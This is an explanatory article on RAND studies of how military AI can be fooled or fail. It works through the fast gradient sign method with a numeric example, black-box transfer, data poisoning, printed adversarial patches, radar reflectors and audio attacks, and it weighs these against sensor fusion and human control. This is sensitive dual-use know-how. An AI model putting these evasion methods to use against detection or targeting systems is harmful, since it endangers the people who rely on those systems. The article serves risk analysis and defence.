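# RAND on adversarial attacks, brittleness and the military use of AI

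## RAND's studies and how AI systems are fooled

The RAND Corporation is an American nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US military. Since 2017 its researchers have been studying whether the armed forces can rely on artificial intelligence that an enemy can trick or that fails when conditions change. This AI is mostly deep learning, which is software built from neural networks. A neural network is a layered mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers train a network by running it on a large collection of examples, such as correctly labeled pictures of vehicles, and adjusting the weights until its answers match the labels. The trained network usually labels new pictures well when they resemble the training examples, but it can fail when they don't or when somebody has deliberately altered them.

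### The studies and who paid for them

RAND runs several federally funded research and development centers, private institutions that the US government pays to do research on its behalf. The National Defense Research Institute works for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the defense agencies. Project AIR FORCE works for the Air Force. RAND also has some money of its own, from donors and from operating income. The main studies, in the order in which the researchers did the work, are these:

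- May 2017 to 2018: Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, asked whether AI could upset nuclear deterrence by 2040. The paper belongs to Security 2040, a RAND series on coming threats. Gifts and RAND's own income paid for it.
- October 2017 to September 2018: Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, worked for the Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources. They asked which military uses of AI would emerge within 10 to 15 years, what legal and ethical problems would follow, what China and Russia were pursuing, and how the Air Force could get the benefits while limiting the risks.
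- December 2018 to late 2019: Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, asked how well the US Department of Defense (DoD) could build or buy, test and sustain AI at scale. Congress had ordered a study of AI in its defense act for fiscal year 2019, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), the DoD office in charge of spreading AI through the department, asked RAND to carry it out.
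- Finished August 2021, published December 2022: Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, asked for the Office of the Secretary of Defense whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from AI that searches camera images, radar images and intercepted signals.
- January 2024: Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, wrote the second of five volumes for the Air Force, which had asked Project AIR FORCE to consider what AI cannot do. The series covers cybersecurity, predictive maintenance, wargames and mission planning.

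Morgan and colleagues wrote their report before Tarraf and colleagues wrote theirs, although it was published later. They issued their draft on October 10, 2018, about ten weeks before the JAIC study by Tarraf and colleagues began, but it was not cleared for public release until March 2020. In their preface, they warn that new organizations and policies had appeared in the meantime and that their account was already out of date when it came out, so it is best read as a document of 2018.

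RAND puts its reports through peer review and states in them that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. These studies show no sign that a sponsor dictated an answer, but sponsors helped choose the questions, which limits what a reader can take from the answers. Tarraf and colleagues began from a premise they found in the wording of the defense act, that DoD needs to be competitively positioned for AI, so they asked how DoD could scale AI up, not whether it should. Guidance from the sponsor and from congressional staff kept them from looking closely at particular uses. In *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, a short summary of the same work, Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021) add that their mandate did not include comparing the United States with other countries or advising DoD on which technologies to pursue. Their review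 of DoD's AI spending is in an annex that is not public.

The JAIC study was critical of DoD, which is some evidence of independence. However, the JAIC paid for the study, and one of the criticisms was that DoD had given the JAIC too little authority and too few resources. That criticism may well have been right, but it is also one the JAIC would be expected to welcome.

The sponsor helped shape the scope of the 2022 study. An enemy can try to make an AI system miss an object that is there (a false negative) or report one that is not (a false positive), for instance by setting out decoys. Zhang and colleagues examined only false negatives, citing limited resources, lack of time and "sponsor preference", so their conclusions apply only to hiding objects. They also took the sponsor's advice on which three kinds of sensor to include, and the report went through a security review with the sponsor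 and a DoD office before release.

Geist and Lohn had private funding and no military client, and they covered a wider range of subjects, including whether a nuclear power might share with its adversary the algorithm that advises its leaders on escalation. They still had contact with government, as officials from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department attended one of the three workshops on which the paper is based.

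### Failures that need no enemy

Brittleness, which RAND researchers also call "fragility," is the tendency of a system that performs well on familiar data to fail when its inputs change slightly or come from new conditions. A program that reliably finds missile launchers in clear summer satellite images might miss the same launchers in snow or under a lower sun, even if a human analyst could still pick them out. *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning* (Waltzman and Szayna, 2019), an opinion article by two RAND researchers, cites an experiment in which rotating a revolver in a scene led a vision system to label it a mousetrap.

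RAND researchers attribute the weakness to the fact that operators know which task they trained the system for but cannot be sure what it learned. A network that scores well on pictures of launchers may have learned to recognize the shape of a launcher, or the kind of road on which launchers tend to park. A test on similar pictures would not reveal which.

Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it processes in use. Unlike brittleness, which is a weakness in the system, it is a change in the world, and a sufficiently robust system could tolerate a good deal of it. Steier and colleagues study it in two tasks that matter to any military network, detecting intrusions and identifying malware. For example, an intrusion detector might be trained on last year's traffic on an air base. If the staff have since installed new software and hackers have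 written new tools, the training data no longer reflects normal traffic. The detector may then raise alarms over harmless activity and miss a real intrusion, even though no one has attacked the detector itself.

### Deceiving the sensor, the training data or the model

Spoofing means feeding false signals to a sensor, or to the system behind it, so that it reports something untrue. Waltzman and Szayna open their article with a story about a US tank brigade whose targeting system watches the battlefield through drones. The enemy gets the system to mistake grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the tank crews shoot at their own comrades two miles away, killing six. They based the story on a real event, but the real tanks had no machine vision, so the case illustrates a danger rather than documenting an AI failure. Spoofing is older than AI and works on people too. Zhang and colleagues point out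 that radio transmitters that insert false information into a radar image can deceive the human analyst as well as the software.

Data poisoning happens earlier, before the system enters service, when an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. According to Geist and Lohn, an insider can replace data, a hacker can swap it, and anyone can plant false samples in openly available collections. An adversary can also set a false precedent through its own behavior, which requires no access. For example, a state could spend years of peaceful exercises moving its missile units exactly as it would before an attack. An AI adviser that learned from this record would associate the pattern with calm.

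In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) sort the weaknesses of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) into 31 classes. They judge that those tied to training data pose the greatest overall risk. One reason is that a flaw that enters during training can persist and spread to every deployment of the model. They did not study targeting systems, so the ranking may not apply there, but a military model that learns from unverified data is exposed to the same kind of flaw.

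An adversarial attack is an input that someone has deliberately altered, using knowledge of how neural networks respond, so that an AI system misreads it. The best-known case, which Zhang and colleagues recount, is a 3D-printed turtle with a special surface pattern that a vision algorithm classified as a rifle. Because such an attack exploits the arithmetic inside the network, a person may ignore the alteration or never notice it. Geist and Lohn apply the idea to nuclear warning. An adversary might believe it had found a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI system would classify as safe while the missiles were already in flight. They concede that this is harder than altering a photograph, because the attacker has to move forces or issue statements rather than just change pixels, but they hold that it is possible in principle.

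### Why a tiny change can flip a decision

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 and which Zhang and colleagues used in part of their tests, is one of the simplest ways to compute an adversarial attack. The attacker starts with a network and a loss function J, a number that grows as the network's answer gets further from the right one. The next step is to calculate the gradient ∇J with respect to the input. For every pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker then nudges each pixel in whichever direction raises the loss:

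x' = x + ε·sign(∇J)

Here x is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and x' is the altered one. The sign function replaces each entry in the gradient with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Each pixel therefore moves up or down by the same small amount ε, or stays unchanged where the gradient is zero. Training uses closely related calculus to adjust the model's weights and lower the loss, while the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

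A linear example shows why this works so well. Take a detector that multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values (an image of 100 by 100) by a weight, adds up the products, and reports "launcher" if the total is above zero. The weights are positive for some pixels and negative for others, with an average size of 0.01. A picture of a real launcher scores 0.6. Now the attacker sets ε to 0.01, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by that amount and brightens every pixel that has a negative one. (This is just what the formula prescribes: for a real launcher, a lower score means a higher loss.) If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is very hard to see. But each pixel now pulls the score down by 0.0001 on average, and there are 10,000 of them:

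10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The score drops from 0.6 to −0.4 and the label changes to "no launcher."

The attack works because all the small changes push the score the same way. If each pixel instead moved up or down by 0.01 at random, and every weight had a size of exactly 0.01, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.01, a hundredth of what the attack achieves. A detector can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail on a crafted one that looks cleaner. The attack's effect also depends on the number of inputs. With 100 pixels instead of 10,000, and weights of the same size, it would move the score by only 0.01.

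A neural network is nonlinear, but it behaves almost linearly over a small enough step, with the gradient in place of the weights. The sum above is therefore a fair guide to the mechanism, though not an exact forecast for any given network.

The formula also assumes that the attacker can set every pixel, which requires access to the image data somewhere between the camera and the network. Zhang and colleagues think an enemy is unlikely to get that access with a remote military sensor. An attacker can instead use an adversarial patch, a pattern that they compute in a similar way and then print or paint, so that the camera captures it as part of the scene. An army might lay one on the roof of a truck to keep a drone's software from detecting the truck.

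### How much the attacker has to know

An attacker needs a network to calculate a gradient on. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including every weight, as an enemy would after shooting down a surveillance drone and extracting a working copy of its detector. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the target model. An army that knows only that enemy drones carry an image recognizer can still photograph vehicles, train a stand-in network on the photographs and compute its attack on that network. Zhang and colleagues treat these as two ends of a spectrum and expect a real opponent to fall in between, for example by having the training images without knowing the network's design.

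Black-box attacks can work because networks that learn the same task from similar data tend to pick up similar patterns. An alteration that fools the stand-in will therefore often fool the target too, an effect called transfer. As Geist and Lohn warn, this means that keeping a model out of an enemy's hands does not by itself make it safe.

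## How RAND weighs fragility against military benefit

The RAND researchers who found deep learning fragile did not conclude that the armed forces should do without it. Tarraf and colleagues treat fragility mainly as a reason to expect some uses to arrive later than others. Morgan and colleagues count it among the risks of military AI and weigh those risks against the danger of falling behind China and Russia.

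### Four factors, three classes and a timetable

Tarraf and colleagues drew mostly on interviews, 59 of them in DoD, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine in universities. They also did six case studies of DoD's history with AI and other technologies, and read the technical literature. They acknowledge that their sample depended partly on who was available, especially in industry, and they did not interview the national laboratories or the intelligence agencies. They relied on their own technical expertise as well to judge the state of AI. Their timetable is therefore an expert estimate, which they call a rough rule of thumb.

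They start from the observation that two tasks can look alike to a user and be very different for an engineer. In 2019, software could already recognize cats in pictures from the web for somebody sitting in the Pentagon. Recognizing missile launchers in satellite images, in real time and on a battlefield, might not have been feasible. Four factors account for the difference: how far the operator controls the environment, what resources (data, computing power and bandwidth) are available, how fast the system has to answer, and what happens if it fails. Here is how two applications compare:

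| Factor | Managing personnel records | Finding missile launchers during a battle |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the environment | High: an office network in the United States | Low: weather, terrain and an enemy who moves and hides |
| Resources | Years of records and ample computing power | Few relevant images and unreliable data links |
| Tempo | Hours or days | Close to real time |
| Consequences of failure | A wrong entry that a clerk can correct | A missed launcher or a strike on the wrong vehicle |

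RAND uses the term "enterprise AI" for applications such as personnel management. Operational AI, at the other end of the range, includes air defense systems such as Patriot and Aegis. Mission-support AI lies between the two. One example is Project Maven, which DoD launched in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. The drones collected the video in the war zone, but it was processed in the United States.

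The same algorithm can fall into more than one class, depending on how the military uses it. A launcher detector is mission-support AI when it helps analysts at their desks and operational AI when it feeds targets to a battery under fire. Tarraf and colleagues do not give the four factors a numerical scale or explain how to weigh a task that does well on three and badly on the fourth. They say only that the factors tend to vary together in practice.

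If DoD invested adequately in all three classes of AI from 2019, RAND's researchers expected enterprise AI to be ready for use at scale within five years, most mission-support AI in five to ten years, and most operational AI in more than ten. They based the five-year windows on industry planning practice, not on a measured rate of progress. "At scale" means that DoD has moved beyond pilots and isolated uses and is using AI to its full potential across the department. The forecast covers recent advances such as deep learning, so the long service of Patriot and Aegis does not contradict it.

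Fragility is only one reason for the long wait. Engineers had also built most of the software for commercial conditions, where a system can reach the cloud whenever it needs retraining. And they often had to handcraft a network for each application, so success on one task did not carry over to the next.

### Why a false alarm can be better than a miss

Commercial software may also aim at the wrong target for military purposes. Precision is the share of flagged objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the software flags:

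precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false positives)

recall = correct flags / (correct flags + false negatives)

Lisa Porter, a senior Pentagon research official, told a House committee in December 2018 that commercial search applications favor precision over recall. This makes sense for shoppers, who want good results on the first page and won't notice which shops are missing. Tarraf and colleagues argue that software that helps analysts find missile launchers should favor recall (finding as many launchers as possible) over precision (having most of its flags be correct).

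Suppose that 10,000 image tiles contain 20 launchers. One program flags 10 tiles, all correctly, for a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 50 percent. A second program flags 190 tiles, of which 19 show launchers, for a precision of 10 percent and a recall of 95 percent. Analysts who use the second program have to dismiss 171 false alarms, but they still skip 98 percent of the tiles and miss one launcher instead of ten. This reasoning depends on analysts checking the results. If the second program sent its results straight to a weapon, nine out of ten shots would be at something other than a launcher.

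In a footnote, Tarraf and colleagues say operational AI might arrive sooner than their timetable suggests in digital domains such as electronic warfare, or where failure might do less harm than having no capability at all. They don't develop the idea, but it is the closest they come to a rule for when to use a fragile system.

Aegis, which defends ships against missiles, shows how the rule might work, although it dates from 1983, long before deep learning. For attacks too heavy for the crew to manage, it has a mode in which it can fire without waiting for approval while an operator supervises. Suppose the crew alone could stop half of the incoming missiles and the software could stop three quarters. Judged only by missiles stopped, the software is worth having even though a quarter still get through. A fair comparison also has to count false positives, because an automatic defense can shoot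 down a friendly aircraft, which could not happen with no defense at all.

### The benefits and risks that experts named

Morgan and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, 24 of them under a formal protocol, and counted the answers of those 24. Speed was the most commonly cited benefit, with 13 mentions. A force that observes, decides and acts faster than its enemy leaves the enemy no time to respond. The experts also hoped AI would sift more surveillance data than any team of analysts could, identify targets more accurately, suggest options to commanders, and operate in places too dangerous for crews.

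The risk the experts mentioned most often, seven times, was that AI would make decisions too fast. They also feared that systems might mistake an anomaly for a threat or be spoofed or hacked, that AI could set off arms races, and that operators might trust it too much.

The answers on benefits were much more consistent than the answers on risks. Morgan and colleagues measured this with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who give one answer also tend to give the others. It was 0.75 for benefits and 0.13 for risks, but with only 24 people the difference is suggestive at most. The counts of mentions also reflect only what came to mind in an hour's conversation, so thirteen mentions against seven does not mean that the benefits outweigh the risks.

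Morgan and colleagues point out that faster decisions, the leading benefit of military AI, gain little when moving people, equipment and munitions takes longer than deciding, as it often does. They add that developers might sacrifice safeguards and robustness if they choose between competing weapons based on speed.

RAND sorts the risks of military AI into three groups. Ethical and legal risks include breaches of the laws of war and uncertainty about who is responsible for a machine's mistakes. Operational risks include hacking, data poisoning, adversarial attacks, misplaced trust and accidents in complex systems. Strategic risks include the spread of AI weapons to new users and wars that escalate before anyone can stop them.

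RAND discusses deliberate attacks only briefly. It notes that even a network with no outside connection is vulnerable through its suppliers, and that AI may help defenders as well as attackers. It does not say which side will gain the advantage or estimate how often an attack would succeed.

These operational risks can make one another worse. An enemy who fools the software will do the most harm where operators have stopped checking it. Operators may accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. Morgan and colleagues cite an Army study of friendly-fire incidents in the Iraq war, which found that operators "trusting the system without question" was a major factor.

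### The argument from competition

Despite these risks, Morgan and colleagues recommend that the United States stay at the forefront of military AI while taking precautions. They argue that significant advances are likely within 10 to 15 years, that China and Russia are pursuing them aggressively, and that the United States cannot count on a monopoly or even a head start. They call it unacceptable "to cede the field" by not competing while rivals develop dangerous capabilities.

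This is a better argument for research than for deployment. A military that builds and tests target-recognition software learns how to defeat an enemy's version, even if it never trusts its own in battle. The possibility that rivals' systems are just as fragile also gets little weight in the argument. If China relied on a detector that a painted pattern could fool, the United States could exploit that weakness.

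Morgan and colleagues warn that competition can make fragility worse through a "race to the bottom" in which states rush systems into service without enough attention to safety and reliability. In part, they respond by proposing to explore common safety standards with China and Russia, reasoning that no government wants weapons that are unreliable or that an enemy can hack.

In their summary, Morgan and colleagues also say that the Air Force should continue developing AI on the condition that cost-benefit analyses are favorable, and that those analyses should include the enemy's countermeasures. This is a demanding test if the Air Force takes it seriously. Suppose a detector finds 90 of 100 launchers in trials, but cheap camouflage would reduce that to 30. The Air Force should then judge the detector on the 30 and include the cost of restoring its performance. However, they do not carry out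 such an analysis for any system, and they omit the condition when they repeat the recommendation in their final chapter.

The RAND researchers' main precaution is human control. In most cases they want an operator "in the loop," who approves each use of lethal force. Some systems would have an operator "on the loop," who watches and can intervene, and some could run fully autonomously when the tactical situation requires it. All the systems would have an override.

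An operator who approves each strike offers real protection against false positives, because a person can look at the picture and see that the "launcher" is a school bus, but much less against false negatives, because the software won't flag a launcher it failed to detect. Morgan and colleagues observe that when events move too fast for a person to intervene, a supervised weapon may in fact be fully autonomous. Speed, the benefit their experts named most often, therefore partly weakens human control, their main safeguard.

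### When fragility should stop deployment

Morgan and colleagues say that developers should set standards of reliability and predictability during design, and that a system should have to meet them before the military declares it operational. The standards would presumably be higher for systems that can do more harm. But Morgan and colleagues don't suggest a threshold or a way to choose one, and they don't say whether a system has to meet the standards while under attack.

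No single numerical standard can reasonably cover both payroll software and missile defense, but if the standard is left entirely open, competition can lower it. Morgan and colleagues say that if an enemy begins using fully autonomous weapons, US forces should be able to do the same, within the laws of war.

Their countermeasures condition and the exception in Tarraf and colleagues together suggest that a force should field a system only if it does better with the system than without it, after allowing for what the enemy will do and for the harm from false alarms. Neither report states this rule in these terms. Applying it would require error rates measured under realistic conditions, but Tarraf and colleagues judged that testing methods in 2019 were nowhere close to ensuring performance and safety.

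### Nuclear warning and advice

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for any such rule, because one failure could outweigh all the benefits. Geist and Lohn held three workshops on AI and nuclear weapons in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, and sorted the opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance would still be too hard for AI in 2040. "Alarmists" thought AI could upset the balance and should have no part in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focused on an adversary's ability to trick the AI. Geist and Lohn caution that their participants were probably more interested in AI safety than most people in their fields, so Complacents may have been underrepresented.

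Workshop participants disagreed about whether AI could track mobile missile launchers. Russia and China rely heavily on these launchers because an enemy cannot destroy them in a first strike without finding them. At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear-security experts concluded that AI could enable a state to track them. Another group, which included a prominent expert on neural networks that learn to produce convincing fakes, argued that most machine learning is inherently open to manipulation, so the launchers' owners could use adversarial methods to keep them hidden. At the third workshop, participants suggested attacking the sensors and communications instead of the AI.

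If the second group was right, fragility could help keep the peace. A state that is confident it can hide its launchers has less reason to fire them early or build more. Fragility in a warning system has the opposite effect, because the prospect of disguising a launch, as described earlier, could tempt an aggressor to strike first, even if the disguise would not work.

Participants also split over whether leaders should take advice from AI in a nuclear crisis. Some wanted to leave these decisions strictly to humans, and others called that unrealistic. The divide seemed partly generational to Geist and Lohn. They expect AI to play a growing role in decisions on escalation, even if nobody connects it to the launchers. Once a system plays parts of a wargame better than people do, commanders are likely to treat its suggestions as at least equal to those of human advisers. Success in a game may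 not justify that trust, because no nuclear exchange has ever taken place and there is no real data to learn from.

Geist and Lohn also think that AI could make warning systems more reliable. In 1983 a malfunctioning Soviet system reported an American attack that did not exist. They expect the greatest danger just after a new capability appears, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. They call for rigorous testing that includes simulated attacks, but concede that this is fully effective only if the testers can imagine everything an adversary might try. They don't say what should happen if a system outperforms people in ordinary conditions but fails some of those tests.

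### The timetable against systems in use

Counted from 2019, the forecast puts most mission-support AI at scale between 2024 and 2029, and most operational AI after 2029. Maven's growth provides a partial check on that forecast. In 2024 the software company Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 the system had more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps' expanded licensing took effect on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the system is now available to all of the service's commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

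This growth fits the forecast for mission-support AI. It came about seven years later, in the middle of the expected window. Maven does not quite meet RAND's definition of scale, which is AI at its full potential across a department of more than two million people, but it is far beyond a pilot project.

Maven has changed since 2019, which complicates the comparison. Terrill describes it as a battlefield management system, which is closer to operational AI than the video analysis it did then. It has also expanded into enterprise AI, and Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that it now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. Tarraf and colleagues had expected enterprise AI to come first and prepare DoD for the more difficult uses, but Maven started by analyzing drone video and moved into office work later. Because Maven now has both kinds of use, its total number of users doesn't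 show how many people depend on it to recognize targets.

A hundred thousand people can find Maven useful without anyone having measured how often it is wrong. Evidence of reliability would include the share of launchers it misses in snow, under camouflage or with a sensor it was not trained on, and how much worse it does when an enemy tries to deceive it. Wide use also increases the harm a hidden flaw can do. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analyzing data. That may save time and money, but it could also leave fewer independent systems to expose an error.

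Small attack drones are a better test of the forecast for operational AI. Ukrainian forces have used drones whose software keeps following a target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link. This fits the exception for uses where failure does less harm than having no capability, though it does not refute a forecast about deployment at scale in the US military. A jammed drone would probably miss without the software, so the force is usually no worse off if the software loses the target, unless the drone hits civilians or friendly troops instead. When drones are cheap and jamming is common, many battlefield uses may meet that condition, so the exception in the footnote could matter more than the ten-year rule it qualifies.

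## RAND's experiments on hiding objects from AI, and the problem of decoys

The 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the error rates under attack that people need to make such judgements. In its near-future scenario, US forces use cameras, radar and intercepted communications to look for a valuable enemy asset. The sensors collect far more data than people can examine, so AI searches each stream, a fusion program combines the results, and analysts check whatever the program flags.

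In the RAND study, the enemy can hide the asset by repainting a vehicle, covering it or distorting a radio message, but cannot change data inside US computers. Zhang and colleagues excluded that route because it takes a cyberattack, and an enemy who got that far could do more destructive things. This leaves a significant gap, because an enemy might prefer hiding one launcher for months to doing damage that the US would notice. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, cite the RAND study when they write that academic attacks may fail in practice, but they add that for someone who already has access, a cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack.

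### How much secrecy protects a model

The first experiment used CIFAR-10, a public collection of about 60,000 tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, such as cars and ships. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network that labeled 73 percent of the pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, giving the attacker less information each time:

| What the attacker has | Accuracy under attack |
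|---|---|
| The complete model (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the network's design | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. Complete secrecy reduced the damage by only ten points, and an attacker who knew nothing still did 85 percent as much damage as one who knew everything. Zhang and colleagues judge that either attack would be enough to disrupt operations.

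Secrecy could protect a real military system more than it did in this experiment. CIFAR-10 pictures are very uniform, so the attacker's stand-in network may have been unusually similar to the target. Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate an enemy with a different sensor, but this raised accuracy under attack only from 18 to 20 percent. A blur is a milder handicap than having no pictures from the right aircraft.

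They also tried two defenses. In one, the defender trains several models on separate shares of the data, fields one, and replaces it if the enemy steals it. But models trained on a third of the data scored only 10 to 12 percent under the black-box attack, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all of it. The other defense scrambles each picture before the network processes it, in a way the enemy can't easily copy. It made the attacks much less effective but cut the network's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

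### Printed patches in the desert

For a more realistic test, the researchers drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They trained three detectors on three sets of overhead images and calculated patches with full knowledge of each detector. When they inserted the patches digitally into images, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors.

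Printed patches were much less effective. Without them, the detectors located the Jeep in most frames, although one often labeled it a building. With patches attached and the camera at about 100 feet, the software drew boxes around two objects instead of one. Above roughly that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern, and the patches stopped distracting the software.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an enemy would plausibly need patches the size of football fields, because surveillance aircraft fly at around 25,000 feet and may look from 250 kilometers away. This extrapolation is weak because the patch's effect depends on how many pixels cover it, and a longer lens can make up for distance. If a detector can recognize a Jeep that is 40 pixels long, but the patch works only when the Jeep is at least 100 pixels long, the patch fails against any camera that shows the Jeep at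 40 to 99 pixels, at any distance. The same patch may succeed against a camera with a powerful lens at 25,000 feet.

The more durable result is that the detectors needed less image detail than the attack did. A defender can use this by shrinking or enlarging each image and running detectors at several scales, since one patch is unlikely to work at every scale.

The test used only one vehicle, one site and an established method of making patches, and Zhang and colleagues give no detection rates for the printed patches. To their credit, they assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the detectors, which a real enemy would rarely have. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the original results were cherry-picked.

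### A detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues then suppose that a patch works 99 percent of the time and argue that it still would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, a patch that fails in 1 percent of frames allows

30 × 0.01 = 0.3 detections per second,

or one every 3.3 seconds on average. At 40 miles an hour the vehicle would cover about 60 meters between detections, and a clever program could join them into a track. The chance of staying hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames, would be 0.99³⁰⁰, which is about 5 percent.

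According to a note in the paper, the calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated. But successive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show the vehicle from nearly the same angle in nearly the same light, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next.

At the opposite extreme, conditions change only every ten seconds, and the patch either works or fails for the whole interval. It still fails in 1 percent of frames, but the failures come in blocks of 300. The chance of staying hidden through a ten-second interval rises from 5 percent to 99 percent, and the average time to first detection grows from 3.3 seconds to more than 16 minutes.

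The truth must be somewhere between these extremes. The Jeep test suggests correlation, because the patches' success depended on the drone's altitude, which changes slowly from frame to frame. Correlation has a disadvantage for the attacker too, because when the patch fails, it fails for long enough to give the tracker an unbroken run of detections.

### Later tests of printed patches

Two studies from 2026 partly support RAND. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patches on cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 meters up (roughly 130 and 200 feet). Their attacker, like RAND's, had full knowledge of the detector. At the lower height, a roof patch cut the detector's confidence to between 20 and 34 percent of normal. Results at the greater height varied more, and in one sunny test confidence stayed at 75 percent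 of normal.

These figures show that 100 feet is not a general upper limit, but they don't show how many cars the detector missed. If the detector normally gives a car a confidence of 0.9 and flags anything above 0.25, it will still flag the car when its confidence falls to 30 percent of normal, or 0.27.

Part of the effect may also be unrelated to adversarial design. In their digital tests, Woo and Lee measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately a detector locates and names objects. A random pattern on the roof cut the score from 56 to 20, and a calculated pattern cut it to 6, so most of the loss came from simply covering the roof with a pattern.

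In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) limited their patches to colors their printer could produce. They detected no effect from the printed decals, but their test could not rule out a success rate as high as 13.3 percent. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 percent, so the decals may have worked as well as expected.

### Radar and voices

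Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from echoes that a moving sensor collects along its path. It works at night and through vegetation, but only trained analysts can read the images well, so the task is tempting to automate with AI. Zhang and colleagues took public radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, pasted onto wider backgrounds, and added simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots. Reflectors on the vehicles cut the detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32, while those scattered at random had no effect.

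Retraining on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56. Zhang and colleagues note that bright spots draw attention, so the US side might send a camera for a closer look. They conclude that reflectors are a poor way to hide. But retraining only helps after somebody has discovered the trick. The researchers expected that large enough reflectors could obscure a scene completely, but they did not test this. Retraining would not help in that case, because the image would no longer contain the vehicle.

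To study intercepted communications, RAND tested software that identifies speakers, using Mandarin recordings of 100 people. The software was right 82 percent of the time on clean recordings. Accuracy fell to 75 percent at lower volume, 70 percent under an adversarial attack, 56 percent with added static and 32 percent with a reduced sampling rate (fewer measurements of the sound per second). A defender can counter a reduced sampling rate by training the software on many sampling rates or by converting every recording to the lowest one.

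This comparison put the adversarial attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. It worked almost perfectly against transcription. The researchers made software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward," without any change a listener could hear. The attack failed over a real radio link, but the link was so noisy that the software could not transcribe unaltered recordings either. Zhang and colleagues cite a newer attack that succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time over the air in laboratory conditions, and say that attacks on audio could be approaching operational relevance. Their general conclusion that adversarial attacks pose less risk than academic research implies is therefore weakest for audio.

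The worst score in the audio test came from ordinary brittleness. Cutting the sampling rate by just 10 percent significantly reduced accuracy, although people could not hear the change. Zhang and colleagues play down adversarial attacks, arguing in part that simpler tricks are often cheaper and more effective. That gives the armed forces less reason to fear calculated patterns, but it does not make the software more trustworthy.

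### What combining sensors can and cannot do

RAND's strongest reply to these doubts is that an enemy has to deceive several sensors at once, because painting a roof doesn't hide it from radar and a radar reflector doesn't disguise a voice. Zhang and colleagues accept that a determined enemy will always find some way to deceive the sensors, but think that combining them can make this extremely costly.

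How much protection this gives depends on how the system combines its sensors. Suppose that each of three sensors misses the asset 10 percent of the time, independently of the others:

| Rule for reporting an object | Share of real objects missed | Sensors a decoy must fool |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.1% | 1 |
| At least two detect it | 2.8% | 2 |
| All three detect it | 27.1% | 3 |

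As with the video frames, the first two figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. If all three tend to fail in the same conditions, a vote adds little.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a fatal accident. On March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to the federal investigation on which RAND relied, the camera did not detect the pedestrian until two seconds before impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times and each time discarded the record of their earlier movement, so it could not predict that the pedestrian would cross the car's path.

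Two of the three sensor systems had failed to detect the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. Zhang and colleagues recommend a system that keeps a running model of the objects around it and matches new detections to old ones, even when the label changes. Uber later made such a change, and investigators reported that it would have prevented the collision. The case shows how a fused system can fail by accident, but Zhang and colleagues did not build one and attack it.

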